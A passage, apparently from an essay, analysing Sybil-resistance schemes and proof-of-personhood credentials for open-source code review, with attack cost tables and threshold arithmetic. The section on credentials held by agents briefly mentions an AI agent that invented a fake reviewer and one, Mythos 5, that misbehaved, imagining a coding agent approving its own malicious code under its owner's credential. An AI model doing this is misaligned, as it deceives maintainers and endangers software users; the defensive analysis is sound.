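The route length w has to be large because two honest people's routes would otherwise rarely cross. In a simulated network of a million people, w was about 2,000, so each attack edge let in nearly 2,000 Sybils. Long routes are also more likely to enter the attacker's part of the network. Beyond about 15,000 attack edges, SybilGuard no longer limits the number of Sybils.

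In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues replaced the long route with thousands of short ones and compared only the last link of each. In the same simulated network, each participant sent 10,000 routes of ten steps. The network had about 10.9 million links, which a route can cross in either direction, so there were about 21.9 million possible last steps. Two honest participants can expect 10,000² / 21.9 million, or about 4.6, matching last steps, and the chance that they have none is about 1%.

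An attacker has far fewer last steps to work with, because in each round of routes one attack edge gives the Sybils at most ten among the honest participants. To handle routes that enter the attacker's part of the network, a second rule prevents any one of the checker's last links from admitting many more newcomers than the average. With both rules, the number of Sybils accepted per attack edge grows only with the logarithm of the number of honest participants. In tests, it was about 10 in three networks and 20 in a fourth, which linked co-authors of research papers.

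Both protocols assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing. In a random walk, which follows a randomly chosen link at each step, the current position gradually stops depending on the starting point. The mixing time is the number of steps this takes, and in a fast-mixing network it grows only with log n. If honest participants form clusters with few links between them, short routes tend to stay within their own cluster, and honest people in other clusters look like Sybils.

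SybilLimit's guarantee also excludes a small fraction of honest participants, usually those close to attack edges. This matters more for a software project than the small fraction suggests, because attackers choose whose trust to seek. Someone who wants to get a change into a particular project will approach its reviewers, who then lose the protection.

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed SybilRank for companies that can see their whole network (*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*). The company checks a few accounts by hand and gives them a fixed amount of trust. At each step, every account divides its trust equally among its neighbours. After about log n steps, where n is the number of accounts, the company stops and ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of links.

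The process must stop early, because each account's trust eventually depends only on how many links it has, which makes the ranking useless. In a small example with five honest accounts and four Sybils, Cao and colleagues started with 648 units of trust on two honest accounts. After four steps, the honest accounts held 550 units and the Sybils held 98. In a fast-mixing network where the attack edges fall at random, the number of Sybils that rank above honest accounts grows with log n per attack edge.

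### Treating votes as a flow

A project may not need to decide which accounts are genuine if it can limit how many votes come in over each attack edge. It can do this with maximum flow, which treats trust like water in pipes. Each link has a capacity, and the narrowest set of links between two points limits how much can pass from one to the other.

Advogato, a website for free-software developers, ran an early trust network. *Attack resistant trust metrics* (Levien, 2002) describes how the site decided who belonged to the community and could post. Starting from a trusted "seed", it gave each member a capacity that fell with distance from the seed. Each member used one unit of capacity to be accepted and could pass on the rest. An attacker who fooled a member with a capacity of three could therefore get at most two false accounts accepted through that member, however many the attacker created.

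After about 18 months the site had more than 1,000 active members and very little spam, which Levien considered strong anecdotal evidence. *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* describes a way around the limit. An attacker fools one member near the seed and many distant ones, then gets the nearby member to certify the distant ones. This brings the distant members closer to the seed and raises their capacities, so the attacker's gain can grow with the square of the effort. A reader objected that the argument depends on how one interprets Levien's model of an attack.

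*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, a system for websites that rank content by votes. SumUp limits each attack edge to about one vote. A trusted vote collector hands out a limited number of tickets, which spread outwards through the network. Each link can carry one vote, plus one more for every ticket that passes along it. Links close to the collector can therefore carry several votes, while links beyond the reach of the tickets can carry only one. An attacker with five distant attack edges can cast about five votes, whether they have ten accounts or ten thousand.

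SumUp limited false votes to about the number of attack edges and still collected over 90% of honest votes on networks taken from YouTube and Flickr. Tran and colleagues also applied it to voting records from the news site Digg and found hundreds of suspicious articles among those marked as popular. They checked a sample by hand and estimated that at least half of the suspicious articles showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack.

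| System | What gets past the defence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | Nearly 2,000 Sybils per attack edge among a million people | Fast mixing, fewer than about 15,000 attack edges |
| SybilLimit | 10 to 20 Sybils per attack edge in tests | Fast mixing, fewer than about 100,000 attack edges among a million people |
| SybilRank | A number of highly ranked Sybils that grows with log n per attack edge | Fast mixing, randomly placed attack edges |
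| Advogato | One less than the capacity of each fooled member | The attacker cannot raise members' capacities |
| SumUp | About one vote per attack edge | Few voters compared with the whole network, no attack edge near the collector |

### Why there has to be a trusted starting point

All these systems start from somebody already trusted, whether the participant doing the checking, Advogato's seed or SumUp's collector. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that this is unavoidable. They considered symmetric reputation functions, which score accounts only by the pattern of links between them, so two accounts that swap places in the pattern also swap scores. According to Traupman's summary, any such system is open to Sybil attack.

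An attacker can copy the pattern of endorsements in a network. Suppose a project has 100 contributors and its lead maintainer has the highest score. The attacker creates 100 accounts that endorse one another exactly as the real contributors do. A symmetric function, which computes scores only from the pattern of endorsements, must then give the false lead maintainer the same score as the real one. To tell them apart, the project has to name at least one person it trusts for reasons outside the network.

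Cheng and Friedman also found that some functions with a trusted starting point do resist Sybils, in the sense that no false account can score higher than the attacker could have scored alone. Maximum flow is one of them. But this does not limit the accounts' combined score, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. Suppose an attacker's only link to the honest contributors has a capacity of three. Each of fifty accounts behind that link can score three, because the system calculates each score separately. If a project lets everyone with a score of at least three approve changes, all fifty can do so. SumUp avoids this by making all the votes share the same capacity.

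Trusting friends of friends conflicts with resisting Sybils. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, studied groups whose members do work for one another and report it. In one of their examples, an agent with an established record invents three others and claims that each did ten units of work for it. If the group trusts everyone the agent recommends, the invented agents can collect real work in return. Seuken and Parkes proved that no system with such strong trust in recommendations can prevent the most profitable Sybil attacks. A system with weaker trust can prevent those attacks, but not milder ones.

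Stannat and colleagues found a flaw in an earlier version of this theory, which treated the attack as requiring no work even though the attacker had first done some real work. Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction. The practical difficulty remains, because projects rely on recommendations to find new reviewers.

### Testing flow ratings on payments between agents

Most of these systems date from the era of file sharing and early social networks, but the idea is still in use. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft technical specification, calculates trust as a flow from seed identities whose scores are fixed at 1.0. In *Anduin* (2026), Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle tested flow ratings on purchases by AI agents. Circle issues the digital dollar used for most of the payments.

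The data covered 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026 on x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. A typical payment was one cent. To rate an unfamiliar service, Anduin starts with the services a buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. Trust passes along these connections, and the size of each payment limits how much trust it can carry.

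An attacker can invent customers and have them pay the attacker's own service, which costs only transaction fees because the money comes back. But these payments don't raise the service's rating for a buyer until the invented customers also pay a service that buyer already uses, and the attacker can't recover that money. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker who spends m dollars on these unrecoverable payments cannot raise the rating above m, however many identities they create.

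They compared six rules using the 813 buyers who later tried a service that was new to them but already established with other customers. The second column below shows how often a rule's first choice was the service the buyer tried next. The third shows the cost of putting a false service in first place for all 813 buyers.

| Rule | Correct first choice | Cost of the attack | Cost as a share of the buyers' spending |
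|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | Almost 0% |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% |

Plain maximum flow was secure but not very useful, because several services tied for first place for 78% of buyers. Amplified flow pools the unused capacity of customers who pay the same new service. It predicted purchases about as well as counting shared customers, but cost 23 times as much to manipulate. When services are ranked by counting all customers, an attacker could get into every buyer's top 25 for $310, even though this method looks safest in the table.

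These results are encouraging for buying one-cent services, but the sums are tiny for anyone who wants to plant a backdoor in widely used software. Capturing only the largest buyer cost $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's service, so it doesn't cover someone who provides a good service for a year and then abuses the trust, much like the xz Utils attacker. In code review, the equivalent of paying a trusted service would be doing useful work for a trusted project, which agents can now do cheaply.

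### Evidence from real social networks

Experiments on real networks have challenged both main assumptions, that honest networks mix fast and that attack edges are scarce.

Viswanath and colleagues (2010) compared several of the defences and found that, despite their different methods, all of them in effect rank accounts by how well connected the accounts are to the trusted starting point. That makes the defences a form of community detection, which looks for tightly connected groups. Cao and colleagues explain that if honest users form several communities, a defence that starts in one may classify members of the others as Sybils. In a software project, the other communities might be the translators, or the few people who maintain the version for an unusual type of computer.

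Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on three real networks and found that walks of 10 to 15 steps mixed well enough, but they had first removed people with fewer than five links. That would be a serious omission in open source, where many contributors are casual. Mohaisen and colleagues (2010) measured mixing directly and found it slower than the defences had assumed. Cao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mixing time in such networks grows with log n from a higher base or grows faster than log n. SybilRank is less sensitive to slow mixing because it needs only the honest part to mix faster than the whole network and can start from trusted accounts in many communities.

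The second assumption fared worse on Renren, a large Chinese social network. Yang, Wilson and colleagues studied fake accounts there, using data from the company, in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2014). Cao and colleagues report that in the first version of the study, published in 2011, about 70% of the detected fakes had no links to other fakes. Such accounts are linked only to real people, so every link they have is an attack edge. A limit of ten Sybils per attack edge doesn't help when each Sybil has several attack edges of its own.

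SybilRank did much better on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Almost all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. When Tuenti's staff relied on user complaints, only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that finding 180,000 fakes would take about 570 working hours with SybilRank and 10,300 without it.

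Unlike the other network, Tuenti let new users join only by invitation, which may explain much of this. Every fake account therefore had at least one link to whoever had invited it, and many fakes were linked to one another. Even on Tuenti, the share of fakes dropped sharply above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, first to about 50% and then to 10%. Cao and colleagues attribute this to fakes that had befriended many real users and so ranked high. Tuenti kept its estimate of the total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't tell what proportion SybilRank missed.

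Later systems used more than the pattern of links. Attackers can befriend large numbers of real users with simple tricks, so *Íntegro (2017)* predicts which users are likely to accept fake friends and gives their links less weight. At Tuenti, it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank, according to Boshmaf (2016). Facebook's SybilEdge, described in *Friend or Faux (2020)*, uses whom new users send friend requests to and how those people respond. It could usually tell fakes from real users after a few requests.

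In 2013, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues reviewed this research in *SoK* and explained its close connection with the theory of random walks. They proposed the more modest goal of identifying a trustworthy region around a known honest user instead of classifying everyone in the network. That goal suits code review better, since a project needs only a few reliable reviewers and doesn't have to judge every account on GitHub.

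### When two approvals are enough

Even a defence that works as promised may be too weak for code review. Suppose an attacker has g attack edges and the defence lets through at most b Sybils for each. The attacker can then supply g × b approvals. A project can be sure that at least one approval comes from somebody else only if its approval threshold satisfies

k > g × b.

Under SumUp, an attacker with two attack edges could add about two false votes. That would hardly matter for a popular Digg article, which might receive 4,000 votes, but it would be enough in a project that requires two approvals. The table compares the two situations for SumUp, where b is about 1, and for SybilLimit, where b was about 10 in a network of a million people.

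| Attack edges (g) | False votes as a share of 4,000, if b = 1 | Approvals needed for one to be genuine, if b = 1 | Approvals needed for one to be genuine, if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025% | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.125% | 6 | 51 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 21 | 201 |

SybilLimit's b would probably be lower in a smaller network, but no protocol that relies on mixing alone can reduce it to zero. Yu and colleagues proved that an attacker can always hide a fixed number of Sybils behind each attack edge without noticeably slowing the network's mixing, so to such a protocol the result looks just like a slightly larger honest network. These Sybils matter little in online voting, but they are enough to defeat a threshold of two.

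SumUp also has a problem in small projects. It allows about one vote per attack edge only if the edges are far from the vote collector, and in a team of ten nobody is far from the lead maintainer. Suppose the maintainer collects the votes, has five links and hands out ten tickets evenly. Each link gets two tickets and so has a capacity of three votes. If one of the five links leads to an attacker, the attacker can add three false approvals.

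The original SybilGuard design sorts accepted accounts into groups and guarantees that at most g groups contain Sybils. Yu and colleagues suggested storing copies of a file across g + 1 groups, so that an honest account holds at least one. A project could similarly group reviewers by the maintainer who first vouched for them and count only one approval per group. If Ana had vouched for two reviewers, their approvals would count as one, and an attacker who had fooled her would have to fool a second maintainer to reach a threshold of two. The threshold k would then only need to exceed g, the number of fooled maintainers, however many accounts each had let in.

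This also disadvantages honest reviewers, because two capable people whom Ana recruited would count as one reviewer. If she had recruited everyone in the project, her recruits could never supply two approvals between them. The project still doesn't know g, because maintainers who knew which contributors were attackers would remove them.

### Key signing in Debian and the Linux kernel

Some software communities have long kept trust networks. Debian's developers sign one another's cryptographic keys, traditionally after meeting in person and looking at an identity document. People who want to become developers need signatures from existing developers. In Levien's terms, each key is a point in the network and each signature is a link.

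The simplest way to use such a network is to trust any key that a chain of signatures connects to one's own. Levien also calls this the weakest method, because a single mistaken signature can let in any number of false keys, much as Douceur's attackers could vouch for one another once accepted. Requiring several signatures is safer, but Levien showed that if some accepted member has only n signatures, an attacker who controls those n signers can always get a false member accepted. The attacker has them sign a new key, which then looks as well supported as the genuine one.

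Levien distinguishes taking over someone's key from fooling them into signing one, for example with a forged email from a friend. Meeting in person makes the second attack much harder, because one person would have to appear before the same developers twice under different names. Debian's members also decide on each application, rather than automatically admitting anyone with enough signatures, and they keep a list of developers' keys. The signatures are therefore evidence for that decision, and the system's strength comes more from the meetings and the list than from the shape of the network.

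The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, built a similar network of signed keys after intruders broke into their main website, kernel.org, in 2011. Maintainers use their keys to sign the collections of changes they send to Linus Torvalds, who leads the project. This makes it hard for an outsider to pose as a maintainer, but it doesn't authenticate every reviewer. A review is only an endorsement, credited in a line of text with a name and an email address, and a stranger can offer one without a signed key.

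### Vouch

The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch in February 2026, when many open-source projects were receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated contributions. A project that uses Vouch keeps a public list of people someone has vouched for, and can block pull requests from everyone else. The project can also denounce people who behave badly. Each project decides who may vouch and what a vouch allows.

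The first of those choices largely determines how well Vouch resists Sybils. If only maintainers can vouch, each mistake admits one account, so b is 1. An attacker who wants five accounts has to win over a maintainer five times. If people on the list can vouch for others, the project is using Levien's weakest method, and one mistake can admit any number of accounts. Denouncing an account is also more effective when only maintainers can vouch, since the person behind it would need a maintainer to vouch for their next one.

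Projects can also use one another's lists, so that established contributors don't have to introduce themselves to each project. But a project that does this also accepts the other projects' mistakes. Suppose each project has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of vouching for a particular attacker, independently of the others. A project that accepts the lists of 20 others then has a 64% chance of admitting that attacker. This may be acceptable if a vouch only lets people open pull requests, which a maintainer still has to review, but it would be reckless to count approvals from everyone on those lists.

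## Proof that a reviewer is a distinct human

When a maintainer vouches for two newcomers, both accounts may belong to the same person. Proof of personhood is meant to rule this out. It is evidence that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account in the same system, and most designs provide it without revealing the person's name. A project that had this proof for every reviewer would no longer have to use track records or trust links to guess how many people were behind its approvals.

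### How it differs from other checks

Websites already check their users in several ways that look similar but answer different questions.

| Check | What it establishes | Can one person pass for two accounts? | Does it reveal a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identification, such as a passport check | Who the person is | Not if the checker compares records | Yes |
| Bot detection, such as a CAPTCHA | That the activity looks human | Yes | No |
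| Authentication, such as a security key | That whoever logs in holds the account's key | Yes | No |
| Proof of personhood | That the holder has no other account here | Not if it works as intended | No |

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI has weakened many of the older checks that someone is a distinct human. Software can produce a convincing selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and phone numbers and security keys are too easy to collect in quantity. Its proposal therefore relies on AI being unable, as of 2024, to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. Enrolment involves a check in the physical world at some point, and cryptography then lets people prove the result online. The assumption about cryptography has to be rechecked as AI improves at mathematics.

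### Enrolling each person once

Every design needs a way to notice when somebody comes back for a second credential. The oldest approach makes everyone enrol at the same moment. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, proposed "pseudonym parties", which work roughly like this:

1. Organisers announce a time and place. Several cities can take part if they all use the same time.
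2. Everyone who wants to enrol turns up. Nobody can be in two places at once.
3. Each person receives one digital token, which carries no name.
4. The organisers repeat the event periodically.

Running more copies of an agent doesn't help, because none of them can attend in person. In 2017 Maria Borge and colleagues applied this in-person check to cryptocurrencies, so that influence would depend on being a person instead of on computing power or money. Ford's later *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) applies it to online voting. The drawbacks are that people have to travel and trust the organisers not to give a friend two tokens.

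Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, moved the gathering online. Every one to three weeks, all participants log in at the same time and have two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle shows a set of photos in two different orders, only one of which tells a story. Participants reach full "human" status after four sessions and lose it if they keep missing or failing them. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, report that bots had not managed to create accounts by May 2022. They think, based on anecdotal evidence, that an unusually quick person could maintain two accounts, or very rarely three. But the design depends on people being able to solve puzzles that software can't, which seems unlikely to hold in 2026.

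World, formerly Worldcoin, uses the body itself. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded it. Blockworks' *Proving 'Humanness' Is No Easy Task on the Internet* reports an explanation of enrolment by Alex Blania, another co-founder:

1. The person visits an Orb, a device that photographs their irises, and links it to an app on their phone.
2. The Orb checks that it is looking at a live human and converts the image into a numerical code.
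3. World's system compares the code with those of people who have already enrolled.
4. If it finds no match, it adds the person to a list of members. The app can later prove that its owner is on the list without revealing which entry is theirs.

Blania said that only the signed code leaves the device and that World has no database of biometric data. But a system can't recognise a returning person unless it keeps something derived from each iris. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this a stored "iris code" and point out that people can't replace a leaked biometric as they would a password.

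An issuer can also use existing records. Tax offices and passport authorities try to give each person one number, so an issuer can mark a number as used without recording which credential it gave in return. Adler and colleagues also consider credentials based on vouching, but find them weaker at establishing uniqueness because someone with two separate social circles may get a credential from each.

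Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential by two requirements that any of these methods might meet, and they don't favour one method over the others. First, the issuer gives each person at most one credential, and either sets an expiry date or regularly checks that the original holder still has it. Second, the holder can use the credential under a separate pseudonym for each service, and nobody can trace a pseudonym back to the holder or connect it to their other pseudonyms.

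### A separate pseudonym for each project

By the early 1990s, cryptographers had a way for a project to recognise Ana the second time she registers without learning who she is. *Is-A-Person Credentials* (1993) treats a pseudonym as a cryptographic key and any readable name as decoration. *Re: Pseudonyms and Reputations* (1994), a mailing-list post, quotes Hal Finney's suggestion for limiting people to one pseudonym per forum. An agency that can recognise people it has seen before gives each person one signature of a type reserved for that forum. Ana disguises her pseudonym before the agency signs it and removes the disguise afterwards. The agency knows that Ana asked to join but never sees the signed pseudonym that she shows the forum.

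Newer designs also hide which services Ana uses. Her phone creates a secret s when she enrols, and the issuer adds the matching public key to its list. Each project has a fixed context name c. When Ana registers, her phone computes

n = H(s, c),

where H is a hash function, so nobody can feasibly work out s from n. Cryptographers call n a nullifier. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the project that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, the statement is that Ana knows the secret behind some key on the issuer's list and computed n from it. The project checks the proof and then looks for n among its existing accounts.

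If Ana tries to open a second reviewer account at the same project, s and c are the same, so n is the same and the project rejects the account. At another project, c is different, so n is too. Even if both projects and the issuer compare their records, they cannot tell from the credential that the accounts at the two projects belong to one person.

If reviewers and authors register in separate contexts, Ana can appear once in each and approve her own change. A ban also works only within one context. A project that expels Ana can keep her out permanently, because she can't produce a different n, but projects that use other contexts can't recognise her. To share warnings about bad contributors, as projects can with Vouch, they would have to share a context, which would let them link her accounts. Many open-source developers already use one public name everywhere and might not mind being linked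 this way.

### How many accomplices an attacker needs

If everything works, each person can have at most one account per accepted issuer in a given context. The project still has to grant write permission separately.

Suppose a project accepts one issuer and requires credentials from authors as well as reviewers. An attacker who writes a change must submit it from their only verified account, so they need k other people to supply k approvals. If the author counts as one of the k, as under SLSA's rule, the attacker needs only k − 1 other people. The same is true if the project lets anyone submit changes without credentials, because the attacker can submit from an unverified account and approve with their verified one.

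More importantly, the limit applies per accepted issuer, so one person could hold a few credentials. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers so that no single one controls who can take part online, and they consider the extra credentials an acceptable tradeoff for privacy and choice. That is reasonable for a social network, where a person can do little with three accounts, but in code review three accounts would let one person act as the author and two approvers.

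With j accepted issuers, each person can supply up to j accounts. A change with k approvals involves k + 1 accounts including the author's, so the attacker needs

⌈(k + 1) / j⌉ − 1

accomplices, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

| Accepted issuers (j) | Accomplices needed, k = 1 | Accomplices needed, k = 2 | Accomplices needed, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

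If a project accepts credentials from three issuers and requires two approvals, one person can open an account with each credential, write a change from one account and approve it from the other two. The project would not notice, because the design prevents anyone from linking the three accounts. The same thing happens if a project accepts one issuer but allows three accounts per credential, an option Adler and colleagues mention for websites.

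### Lent and sold credentials

The attacker may find accomplices easily. Idena paid its verified participants in its own currency, which attracted operators who wanted to run many accounts. These operators paid other people to sit the tests, kept the secret keys to those people's accounts and collected the rewards. Some operators used altered versions of the software that never showed participants their keys. Towards the end of the period that Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, an account earned roughly $2 to $14 per session for at most half an hour of work. They estimated median hourly wages at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where operators are known to have recruited people. In December 2020 one operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 participants.

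Idena had taken precautions against people selling their accounts. A fifth of each account's earnings stayed locked, and a seller who had kept a copy of the key could destroy the account after the sale by withdrawing that money. The buyer would also have needed somebody to pass the next test. These precautions seem to have worked, but operators got round them by hiring people instead of buying their accounts.

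In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts openly join a pool run by a single operator. By May 2022 most of them had.

| Group, May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |
| 23 operators of the largest pools | At least 40% | 48% | – |
| The three biggest of those operators | 19% | 24% | – |

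The 23 operators made up less than 0.6% of the separate parties in the network. Ohlhaver and colleagues identified them by examining all 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. In each, they found accounts acting in unison and passing their earnings to the operator, which suggests that someone else held the keys. They then merged pools that had sent money to each other.

They are less certain how willing the participants were. Operators responsible for about 14% of all accounts admitted paying people to take the tests. Otherwise, the conclusion that participants didn't understand the arrangement rests largely on circumstantial evidence, such as the absence of complaints. For code review, this hardly matters, because an operator who holds the keys can approve a change from every account whether or not the participants understand. (Two of the paper's three authors own Idena's currency,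 and one founded the project. They had little to gain from making its first design look bad, though the findings do support the redesign that followed.)

The last column of the table shows that independent participants kept control and could change the rules, because each pool had one vote however many accounts it contained. This is much like counting by principal. But the operators had revealed their pools voluntarily, because a pool was cheaper to run than separate accounts and they cared more about money than votes. Somebody who wants to approve their own malicious code cares only about the votes and would keep the accounts separate.

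Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports that sellers in China offered verified World accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that an account once cost $30. At that price, accounts for two fake reviewers would cost $60, which is far more than two phone verifications but would not deter anyone as patient as the xz Utils attacker.

Proof of personhood is much better at preventing large conspiracies than small ones. If each accomplice had a 10% chance of giving the scheme away (an illustrative figure), an attacker with 50 accomplices would almost certainly be caught, but an attacker with two would have an 81% chance of going undetected. Even these odds assume that accomplices know they are part of a scheme, and many of Idena's participants probably didn't.

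### Credentials in the hands of agents

A person can also lend a credential to software. Suppose that three of Ana's agents each try to register as a reviewer with her credential. All three produce the same n, so the project gives them one shared account. The project can therefore count approvals by principal without staff records or knowing who Ana is. The agent that invented a reviewer in July 2026 would have needed a second person's credential for that reviewer's approval to count. It could still have posted the reviewer's endorsement if the project let anyone comment.

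Such delegation is already available. In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets people delegate their World ID to an agent so that it can show a unique human is behind it, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World Expands AgentKit as It Bids to Verify the Humans Behind AI* reports that AgentKit now works with coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks that World added in October. These combine agent verification with liveness checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera.

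In code review, a valid credential therefore no longer shows that a human took part. If Ben's agent approves Ana's change under his World ID, the maintainers know that somebody other than Ana is behind the approval, but not whether Ben has heard of the change. They also can't easily hold him responsible. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone doesn't identify an agent's principal, so anyone harmed would not know whom to sue. Ben risks losing his account, which is a real penalty if he can't get another, but much milder than losing his job.

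A project could require agents to declare themselves. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues for explicit delegation and for labelling agents as AI. An honest owner would comply, but Adler and colleagues expect services to have trouble detecting people who register in person and then quietly hand the account to an agent. A liveness check at every approval would be harder to avoid, and it would show that Ben was holding his phone when he approved the change.

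Delegation also creates a risk for honest owners. If Ben's coding agent holds his credential and misbehaves as Mythos 5 did, it could submit malicious code from an unverified account and approve it as Ben. Where k = 1, that approval would be enough to merge the code. Ben would be wise to let the agent comment in his name but not approve.

None of this helps if Ben approves code himself without reading it. He is a distinct human with one account, so the guarantee holds, but he protects the project no better than a fabricated reviewer would. Verification might even make matters worse if maintainers take a "verified human" badge as a sign of quality and check its holder's recommendations less closely.

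### Exclusion, privacy and the power of issuers

Requiring a credential excludes people who can't get one. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Governments could also withhold credentials from dissidents. One remedy is to offer several ways to enroll. Another, which suits code review better, is to require credentials only from people whose approvals count, so that anyone can still submit changes and comment. As shown above, an attacker then needs one fewer accomplice, but the project can offset this by requiring one more approval.

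The privacy objection is strongest against biometrics. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, from the Linux Foundation's LF Decentralized Trust, calls an internet-scale biometric database "an invitation to privacy disaster". Defenders reply that issuers can store very little and that zero-knowledge proofs reveal nothing about the holder. Both claims are fair, but storing little makes it hard to replace a lost credential. If Ana loses her phone and the issuer never recorded which credential was hers, it can't cancel the old one, so it must either refuse her a replacement or let her have two credentials.

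Adler and colleagues suggest credentials that expire quickly, so that Ana waits only briefly for a new one. But in the scheme above, a new credential with a new secret produces a new n, so she looks like a new person to the project. The project would have to close old accounts that their holders didn't renew. Otherwise, Ana could gain another reviewer account with each new credential.

Issuers also have the power to refuse real people and invent false ones. *Who Watches the Watchmen*, by Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, sums up the problem as "Who verifies the verifier?" If a software project is worried about foreign intelligence services, a government's credential won't protect it from that government, which could supply as many false reviewers as it liked. The privacy features would make them hard to trace.

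Adler and colleagues propose audits and competition between issuers. Competition helps people whom one issuer has turned away, but it raises j. A project could instead require every reviewer to hold credentials from two particular issuers. Opening a second account would then require a second credential from each, and neither issuer could invent a reviewer alone. But anyone whom either issuer rejects couldn't take part. A small group of reviewers who already know one another might accept that more readily than a project that needs volunteers.

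### The proposal for the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers are considering replacing their network of signed keys with a system of this kind. Currently, a new developer needs signatures from two existing ones, and Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation maintains the collection of keys by hand. LF Decentralized Trust objects that this process is too much work for most other projects and works only if everyone can see who has signed whose key. In October 2024, the Linux Foundation's head, Jim Zemlin, asked for something better, citing the xz Utils attack.

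According to Affinidi, a company helping to build the proposed Linux ID system, a contributor first gets a credential from a recognised issuer, such as an employer, a government or the Linux Foundation. This credential shows that the contributor is a real person without exposing their personal details. When a maintainer later vouches for the contributor, the maintainer's software issues a signed "relationship credential".

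*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) addresses the underlying cryptography. Its framework also lets people prove selected facts about themselves, such as which institution they belong to. A project could use this to require approvals from reviewers at two different employers, which would reassure users who worry that one company controls all the reviewers.

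The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman joined a session on the plan in February 2026, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026). Kernel maintainers also held a workshop that week, according to the Applied Social Media Lab's *ASML Presents at the Linux Foundation Summit Week* (2026). At a related event, 200 people tried an app for exchanging relationship credentials and made more than 650 connections in a day, or about 6.5 each. This shows that the app is easy to use, but connecting with six strangers at a conference doesn't create the strong trust that the network defences of Yu and colleagues require.

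The abstract for a talk scheduled for 7 October 2026 called the system ready for kernel.org to adopt (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026, in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*). Maintainers were due to review it the next day.

The list of recognised issuers needs attention before then or soon after, because someone with credentials from an employer, a government and the Linux Foundation could pass as three different people. The design lets the kernel community address this by issuing its own membership credentials, but LF Decentralized Trust accepts these as proof of personhood only if each person gets just one. The community would have to recognise anyone who applies again, as it can now when developers meet to sign keys. Keeping relationships private would also stop outsiders from searching the network for suspicious clusters.

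Linux ID probably would not have stopped the attack that prompted it. "Jia Tan" may have been one real person with a false name, who could have obtained one credential and then earned the maintainer's trust through two years of useful work. If the same person also ran the accounts that pressured the maintainer, they would have needed help getting credentials for those accounts, had the mailing list required them. LF Decentralized Trust thinks a state was most likely responsible, and a state could have given each account to a different employee.

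## Whether distinct reviewers judge independently

Even a perfect credential system would prove only that two reviewers are different people, not that they judge independently. Suppose Ana's pull request comes with a confident description. Ben and Carla both read it, skim the code for anything that contradicts it, and approve. If the description is wrong, both are likely to miss the problem, so the project gets little more from two real reviewers than it would from one.

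A good identity check can reveal that one actor controls several accounts, but not that the judgements of two honest reviewers share a source. A shared source is more likely with AI reviewers, since two agents that belong to different people may run the same model.

### When another review adds nothing

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it carries no information beyond the reports already admitted. In symbols, this means

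I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

Here Θ is the fact in question, such as whether a change is malicious, R stands for the reports already admitted, and Z is the new report. The conditional mutual information I measures how much someone who already knows R would still learn about Θ from Z.

Whether a reviewer is an epistemic Sybil depends on what their report says, not who wrote it. Even an honest reviewer is one if they repeat Ben's conclusion in other words, and a fake account isn't one if it points out a real bug that nobody had noticed.

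Bara gives the example of three analysts who predict that a company will default. One has studied its accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction, but all got it from one credit-rating report. The first group has far more evidence behind its predictions.

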